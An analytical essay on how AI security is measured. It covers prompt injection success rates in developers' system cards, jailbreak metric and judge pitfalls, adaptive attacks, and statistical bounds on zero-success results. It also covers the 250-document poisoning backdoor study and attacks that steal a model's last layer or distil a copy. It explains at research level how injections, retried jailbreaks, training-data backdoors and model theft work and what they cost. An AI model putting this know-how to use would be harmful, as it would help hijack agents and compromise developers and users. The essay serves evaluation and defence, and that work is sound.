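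The risk in the computer-use test was also uneven across scenarios. The 0.54% rate represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 attempts. About 7.5% succeeded in the weak scenario, and none succeeded in the other 13. If the risk had been equal across scenarios, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. For a company whose agent works under conditions like those in the weak scenario, 7.5% per attempt is a more suitable planning figure than 0.54%. At 7.5%, 50 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

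Browsing has the highest rate without safeguards, but this rate is hard to compare with the others because the browser attacks came from a different source and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack. The September Gray Swan results allow a somewhat fairer comparison because all the attacks came from the same series of contests. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools.

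Safeguards also help more on some surfaces than on others. In browsing, they cut the share of scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, failed from 80.4% to 7.4%. They helped much less in computer use. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 a single-attempt rate of 17.8% on that surface. The technology publication VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Part of the difference between surfaces may be due to the number of attempts, since 200 tries give an attacker many chances to find something the probes miss.

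### The zero result in the browser

The July card's most striking figure is its prompt injection rate of zero for browsing. The Decoder reported this as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly immune to injection in Anthropic's own software, and called it a big deal because OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The test covered only Opus 5 running in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can control a web browser, with auto mode on. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, and a program checked whether each injection worked. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. Anthropic also reports no successes without extended thinking, although it said in September that users can't turn thinking off in Cowork.

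Opus 5's zero attack success rate with auto mode is mostly due to the safeguards. Mythos 5, a more capable model with restricted access, also scored zero with auto mode, but attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against it without safeguards. Auto mode can therefore stop every attack in this test even when the underlying model is easy to hijack. The 3.70% rate for Opus 5 without safeguards is a better measure of the model's own resistance.

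Cowork always runs probes, so the 3.70% rate, measured without them, applies to no customer. The zero rate doesn't apply to customers who leave auto mode off, because they have the probes but not the classifier. Anthropic gives no browsing figure for that combination.

Such a result may not hold in later tests, as happened with Opus 4.8. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes the card that Anthropic published for that model in May. Safeguards reduced the rate from 31.5% to 0.5% with thinking on, and to zero across all 129 environments with thinking off. The July card gives a rate of 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) for Opus 4.8 with auto mode in both settings. The rate with thinking on had fallen, perhaps because auto mode is stronger than the safeguards in the May test, but the rate with thinking off was no longer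 zero.

The true success rate could still be slightly above zero despite zero observed successes, and it could be higher for attacks that nobody tried. OpenAI makes the same point about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In September, all attacks again failed against Opus 5 with auto mode, this time in 110 environments, but one succeeded against Fable 5.

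### The September corrections

The September card, published with Fable 5.1, reports higher attack success rates against Opus 5 in coding. The same version of Shade, run on the same 40 scenarios as in July, succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, up from 0.56%, and in 27 scenarios, up from 13.

Anthropic had changed the system around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for requests involving hacking or biology, and when one triggers, an older model may answer instead. The September tests included these fallbacks, unlike the July tests. In the coding test, Opus 4.8, which is much easier to hijack, answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5.

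The effect was even larger for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until that changes, the September figures better reflect what customers get, because customers use the whole system.

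Gray Swan also found that earlier test runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The July card gives nearly equal prompt injection rates for Opus 5 in computer use, 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without. The corrected September rates are 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Anyone who relied on the July figures and turned thinking off to save money therefore took a much larger risk than those figures indicated.

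The biggest change came from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks:

| Coding, with thinking | No probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

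Fallbacks account for all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1, but Shade also hijacked Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. Probes stopped about four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, yet Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes again look effective when successes are counted by attempt and ineffective when they are counted by scenario.

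Anthropic calls this a stress test with a "highly permissive threat model". Shade trains on the scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a good reason not to read 91% as a forecast, but they are smaller than they seem because attackers can subscribe to the same coding product and practise on it in private. Anthropic will use the new version as its main coding benchmark, which suggests it no longer finds the old one demanding enough.

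Later in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the agent tests, so a model can resist injection better without resisting misuse better. Anthropic has continued to cover prompt injection separately in its cards, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it among the topics in the November card.

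### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

OpenAI has published less detail than Anthropic on some models. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 card from April 2026 covers prompt injection in a single section, which is limited to attacks OpenAI already knew about and to one surface, the connectors that link the model to outside services. The section gives a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers have to subtract it from 100% to get something like an attack success rate.

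VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.6 makes a similar criticism of GPT-5.2. When the security company Promptfoo tested jailbreaks on that model, the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% if the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures on persistence. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, but a single-attempt rate can mislead in the same way for both.

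The injection rates given here for Google and Meta models come from Gray Swan's tests, as reported in Anthropic's system cards. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 9.2% on the September version of the tests, and Muse Spark had a rate of 16.5% on the July version. These figures can't be used to rank the two models because the scenarios changed between versions. VentureBeat also names outside organisations that tested Gemini 3, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but customers can't learn from a list of testers how often attacks succeed.

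OpenAI gave more detail in an August update to its GPT-5.6 card, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority. OpenAI tested these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models, and about 0.05% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Indirect injections, which are hidden in material such as emails, web pages and code, succeeded far more often, with average rates of 2.94% against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol.

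In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna was the hardest of the three to hijack and Sol the easiest. The order was reversed in Gray Swan's July benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Both sets of results may be correct, because OpenAI uses different attacks and averages over single attempts. But a customer who saw only one set would choose as safest the model that did worst in the other.

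## Why attack success rates are hard to compare

OpenAI and Gray Swan both measured attack success rates (ASRs), but their tests ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures its quantity accurately. The paper's examples come from jailbreak studies, but both conditions apply to any ASR.

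Attack success rates can't be compared directly when they measure different things, a problem Chouldechova and colleagues found in well-known jailbreak papers. A medical trial would have the same problem if it reported that 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old drug were alive after three. Those figures don't show that the new drug is better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't help because the survival periods would still differ.

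### 392 attempts against one

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published a jailbreak that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. They compared it with GCG, an established method that adds a computer-optimised string to the request. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

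The two methods allowed very different numbers of attempts per goal. Huang and colleagues used 49 settings and generated eight replies with each, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. GCG refined its string over 500 steps but then got a single reply. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of goals achieved at least once in 392 tries, while the 0.31 is the share achieved in one. With 392 independent tries, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases.

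A fairer test would also allow GCG 392 attempts, for example by using 392 of the strings it generated during its search. GCG might still have a lower success rate, but we can't tell from the published figures.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the settings themselves made a difference by sending each of the same 100 requests to the model 49 times at each setting. The share of all replies that were harmful stayed near 20% at almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose as the settings made replies more random.

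For example, suppose that at a predictable setting, 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do. At a more random setting, the 20 work 84% of the time and the 80 work 4% of the time. The ASR for a single reply is 20% at both settings. If a request counts as a success when any of 49 replies works, the ASR is still 20% at the predictable setting but about 89% at the random one, because a request that works 4% of the time will usually work at least once in 49 tries.

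Retries may also explain much of the success of more elaborate jailbreaks. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each given about 50 attempts per goal, with plain requests sent only once. They reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on Llama 2 and less than 60% for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests worked at least once.

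The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either. Some of the 83% may also be judge error, since a judge that scores 50 replies has 50 chances to make a mistake. Still, a new jailbreak's success rate is weak evidence that the method is effective unless it clearly exceeds the rate from plain repetition.

Papers also sometimes use the same name for different metrics. Suppose a tester tries three jailbreak templates on ten goals. Each template works on four goals, and together they work on eight. The best single template has an ASR of 40%, but the share of goals that at least one template achieves is 80%. Chu and colleagues would call the 80% figure "Top-1", while the paper on the jailbreak tool GPTFuzzer would use that name for the 40% figure.

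### Harmless requests in a test of harm

Even when two rates estimate the same kind of quantity, the tests may measure it badly. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, with ten requests for each of 16 categories. But answering one of the requests in the adult content category, "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", would hardly violate those policies.

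Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks had the highest ASR, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as help with lobbying, without asking it to do so. The ASR for this category is therefore a poor measure of how easily people could misuse the models in politics.

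For the same reason, an ASR of 80% for one type of harm and 40% for another doesn't show that a model is weaker against the first. The requests for the first type may have been milder.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let a be the true success rate of an attack. The judge correctly flags some of the real successes and wrongly flags some of the failures. Its true positive rate (TPR) applies to the share a, and its false positive rate (FPR) applies to the rest:

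expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, half of the attacks succeed against each system and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. With 1,000 attacks per system, the figures work out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 500 | 500 |
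| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes flagged | 380 | 450 |
| Failures flagged by mistake | 80 | 150 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge is quicker to flag its replies. The judge's overall accuracy gives no warning, since it is the same for both systems. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

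a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. The correction requires a sample of human-labelled replies from each system, and few jailbreak studies report their judge's error rates for each model separately.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If no attack works, the measured attack success rate (ASR) will on average equal the judge's false positive rate, so a reported ASR of 2% could come entirely from a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies.

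The choice of judge has reversed at least one published ranking. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight common judges to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under attack. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found 48 real successes. The judges' ASRs for the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Here are four of the judges, with the two models combined:

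| Judge | Real successes found (of 48) | Failures flagged by mistake (of 992) | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 48 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation produced an ASR closer to the human figure than Llama Guard did, even though it missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks and most of the replies it flagged were harmless. The missed attacks and false alarms partly cancelled out, so a plausible ASR is not evidence that a judge labels replies correctly.

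The errors also affected the two models differently. The HarmBench classifier gave an ASR of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier missed most of Llama 3's successes, usually fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly ones about bombs or other weapons. The gap between the models under the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance, and another person might have labelled some replies differently. Still, a paper that used only one of these judges could have rated either model as safer, depending on which judge it used.

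Judges disagree partly because they define harm differently. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others count only text that could plausibly hurt someone. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

Retries make it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 harmless replies 98% of the time. The attack then appears to succeed against a model that never misbehaved. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N, a jailbreak that may try thousands of variations of a request, had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Ahmed and colleagues used a jailbreak also called Best-of-N to extract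 books, and avoided this problem by comparing the output with the real text.

The same paper reports that four automatic judges were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. The judges were tested only on replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. They would do better on a normal mix of replies, which includes many plain refusals that are easy to classify.

Tests of AI agents often avoid much of this problem, because a program can check whether the agent sent the file or approved the payment. But a program that looks for a password in the agent's reply may fail to recognize a refusal that quotes the password.

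### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Many developers test their defences against a fixed set of attacks that aren't adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported ASRs near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they got ASRs above 90% against most of the 12.

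Spotlighting marks the text that a model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. In a fixed test of AI agents, attacks succeeded against these defenses as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% in the fixed test to 96% under adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against a detector called PIGuard, at 71%.

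Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. Part of that gap may come from having hundreds of people try.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets and often detailed feedback, to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. The 90% figures therefore don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the 12 defences by these results, since the tests differed. The results do show that a near-zero ASR on a fixed test is weak evidence of security. Researchers had already learned the same lesson about robust accuracy from the 2018 attacks on image classifiers.

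The gap isn't always this large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack against each of several defences. The adaptive attacks raised the average ASR from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. *AutoDojo* (2026) concludes that a low rate on a fixed test is easy to achieve. It also describes defences that track where information comes from and restrict what it can influence, which should make them immune to reworded injections. These defences work only if someone writes the restrictions correctly, and at least one of them, CaMeL, can make the agent less useful.

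Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in 21 scenarios. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies, while the defending model started afresh each time:

| Defending model | ASR in the first round | ASR within 15 rounds |
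|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that couldn't see them won none with the same 15 tries. Unlike with Llama 2, repetition alone didn't help, and a single-attempt ASR would not have revealed the danger.

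Jain and colleagues then replayed successful attacks without changing them. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. A fixed test often consists of attacks developed against other models, so it may reveal few weaknesses in a new model.

The averages also don't show that the models have opposite weaknesses. When the task was to keep a secret, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. Which model scored better on a benchmark would therefore depend on how many scenarios of each kind it included.

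Newer models remain vulnerable to persistent attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust defending model, succeeded 13% of the time with a limit of 150 queries and 34% of the time with the full budget. Reports should therefore state the attacker's budget with any ASR for an adaptive attacker.

Results from adaptive tests are also hard to compare, because they depend on the attacker's skill. The agent swarms paper reports that it was difficult to compare its attacks with earlier ones, which often lack software that others can run. A weak adaptive attack can make a defence look strong. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that never got enough feedback to improve. It rightly doesn't count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness, and claims only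 that its defence resists fixed attacks.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, includes a prompt injection test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a competing product, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

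The usual upper limit for such a result is the highest success rate, p, at which a test would still show no successes 5% of the time. For n independent attempts:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3 ÷ n

For 720 attempts, ten in each of 72 scenarios, the upper limit is about 0.4%. But attempts in the same scenario are not independent. If an attack using a particular web page fails once, it will probably fail the next nine times. Running each scenario 1,000 times would reduce the calculated limit to about 0.004% but would provide almost no information about a 73rd scenario.

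The cautious alternative is to count scenarios. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%. We can then be 95% confident that ten attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in fewer than about 4% of scenarios of this kind. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) also counts scenarios, and calculates exact limits when a harmful event never occurs.

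The best estimate for a single attempt probably lies between the two limits. If the correlation between attempts in the same scenario is r, and each scenario has m attempts, a standard approximation is:

effective number of attempts = total attempts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. With that value, the 720 attempts are worth about 135 independent ones:

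| Assumption | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| Correlation of 0.48 within a scenario | 135 | 2.2% |
| Only scenarios count | 72 | 4% |

The correlation in the Claude Code test is unknown and can't be estimated from the results, because no attack succeeded. In Anthropic's own computer-use test in July, all the successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario out of 14, which is a good reason to prefer the higher limits.

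The comparison with Codex has the same difficulty. A rate of 5.83% means 42 successes, which must have come from at least five scenarios, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. If there were five, the evidence would be fairly weak, because for two equally secure products, the chance that all five would go against the same one is 1 in 16. If there were 20, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

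Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the models in the results, so the limits don't cover attacks tailored to those models. Even with the safeguards off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average, which was too few for the test to show how much auto mode helps.

The announcement gives two other failure rates for auto mode. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode failed to block 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86%. It also missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests presented auto mode with harmful actions, whereas in the injection test an attack first had to get the model to attempt one. All three rates can be correct, but only the injection test's rate of zero could suggest that the problem is solved.

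In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* later reported that Johann Rehberger's targeted attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode worked in 60% to 80% of runs, with three variants tried five times each. It also reported Anthropic's reply that auto mode was working as designed and was "not a security guarantee".

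The strength of the evidence from a clean result also depends on the harm rate that someone wants to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test in which none of 520 independent prompts produces a harmful reply. This result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For rare but catastrophic harms, a clean result from a test of practical size can't provide much reassurance.

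### What a comparable report states

To compare two ASRs, a reader needs to know what counted as success, how many attempts the attacker had for each goal, and whether one success was enough. Any report of an ASR should also describe the attacker's knowledge and budget, whether the attacks were adapted to the system, and which safeguards were on. It should give the number of scenarios and attempts, with an error margin that allows for repeated scenarios.

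Wan and colleagues add that researchers should publish the judge's instructions, version and cutoff. The cutoff alone can make a large difference. When one of their judges rated replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. They also recommend checking the judge against a small sample of human labels and repeating important comparisons with a second judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

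Anthropic's announcement meets many of these requirements. It gives the number of scenarios and repeats, the product versions, the safeguards, and the model the attacks were developed against. It also notes that the testers used their own browser connection, which lacked the protections in either company's browser connection. But it gives no error margin and doesn't explain how the testers decided whether an attack had succeeded.

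Other near-zero results are harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several developers. For these results, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google counted challenges with 5 to 30 attempts each. A result reported only as "0%" is even harder to interpret, because 2 successes in 720 attempts also round to 0%.

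Fixed tests are still useful because a developer can repeat exactly the same test after every change to a product. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, for example, has 35 coding tasks with planted instructions and 10 without, and runs them in a closed environment with fake secrets. If one attack succeeded last month and eight succeed today, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer can examine the new failures. An adaptive attacker is less suitable for this because its attacks change from run to run.

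An attack can also be too strong to compare products. Kaur points out that if an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its success rate cannot show which is which. The new version of Shade succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios against both Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the number of successful scenarios could no longer separate the two models. An easier fixed test might have shown a difference.

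A fixed test is more useful for detecting regressions than for confirming improvements. If the attack success rate rises on the same attacks, the product has usually become easier to hijack in at least those cases, but a drop may only mean that the developer trained the model on the test.

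## Poisoning, model theft and denial of service measured by the attacker's cost

An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how much money or effort each attempt takes. An attack that works once in 500 tries is a serious threat if each try costs a few cents, but a minor one if each try takes an expert a week. Researchers therefore also measure what an attack requires in money, working hours, queries or, for poisoning, documents planted in the training data.

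### Cost per success

The simplest measure of this kind is:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05 and 0.2% of attempts succeed. The expected cost is $0.05 ÷ 0.002, or $25 per success. A developer can double that to $50 by halving the success rate or doubling the cost of each attempt.

The $25 is the average cost per success over many successes. It pays for 500 attempts, which have a 63% chance of producing at least one success if they are independent. An attacker who wants a 95% chance needs about 1,500 attempts, or $75.

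The average can also hide weak targets. If 2% of attempts succeed against a tenth of the targets and none succeed against the rest, the average is still 0.2%, but an attacker who can recognise the weak targets pays $2.50 per success, a tenth of the published figure.

The formula also omits the cost of developing the attack. If development cost $5,000, a single success costs about $5,025, but the average over 1,000 successes is $30. An attack that is too expensive to use against one company may therefore become cheap per success if the attacker reuses it against a thousand.

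### The 250-document experiment

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers can create one by poisoning the training data, and ordinary tests can miss it because they don't contain the trigger. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needed as a share of the training data, and often assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage such as 0.1%.

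Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, got half or double that ratio. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

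The harmless backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, before a model had learned to follow instructions. They call it a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model's output useless, though it doesn't overload any computers.

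They measured success by perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

If every token in a text has a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than normal writing. The team had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

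The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

### Why a count is better than a share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Those 250 documents were enough to poison either model, but a developer who applied the small model's percentage to the large one would conclude that an attacker needs about 5,400.

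The older assumption of 0.1% is even less accurate, since it would mean about 155,000 poisoned documents for the largest model. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that experiments based on percentages involve amounts of poisoned text that would probably never occur in practice. Such experiments also make larger models look safer, because the same percentage requires more documents as the training data grows. If the required number stays the same, larger collections may make the attack easier, because they draw on more sources where someone could plant a document.

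An evaluator can also convert a count into a cost more directly. If planting a page costs $2 and the developer's filters keep one page in ten, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data has to publish 2,500 pages and spend $5,000. The $2 cost and the one-in-ten rate are invented, and the real values would depend on how the developer collects and filters text.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether anything besides the number of poisoned samples mattered. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many the model had been trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same training batch. The team suspects that the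 model must be trained on poisoned samples in a certain number of separate steps to learn the backdoor.

They reported two further rates for this backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. Both matter because a backdoor that activates at random is easy to notice, however high its ASR.

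In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

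The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor, and the experiment doesn't establish that it holds for models above 13 billion parameters. A more complex behaviour, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in certain situations, may take more documents. Most importantly, the team did not test whether the backdoors survive the instruction and safety training that developers carry out before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and earlier studies disagree about persistence. So 250 documents were enough to backdoor a freshly trained model, but backdooring a finished product could take many more.

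### Recovering part of a model

Measures of the resources needed to steal a model include the number of queries and the money spent on them. A low figure means little without a measure of how much the attacker obtained.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the last layer of each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, even if the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. An attacker who collects enough scores can therefore work out the length of the list and then reconstruct the layer.

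Carlini and colleagues found that the hidden dimension, which OpenAI had not disclosed, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found it for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

The recovered layer matches the original very precisely, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement that narrows this to a rotation or reflection, because the model's final normalisation step places its internal vectors on a sphere. Even a perfect copy of one layer can't be used to answer questions without the rest of the model.

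### Copying a model's behaviour

An attacker can make a working copy of a model by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers did this with commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. The outputs cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the researchers put the cost of the theft at under $300.

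Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was based on a variant of BERT, the public model the researchers used to build their copy. Cohere had also published its model's outputs for some standard text collections, so an attacker could get training data for free. The cost of theft therefore depends partly on what the attacker knows and what the company has already published.

For models that choose between answers, a common measure of the match is:

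agreement = inputs on which copy and original give the same answer ÷ all inputs tested

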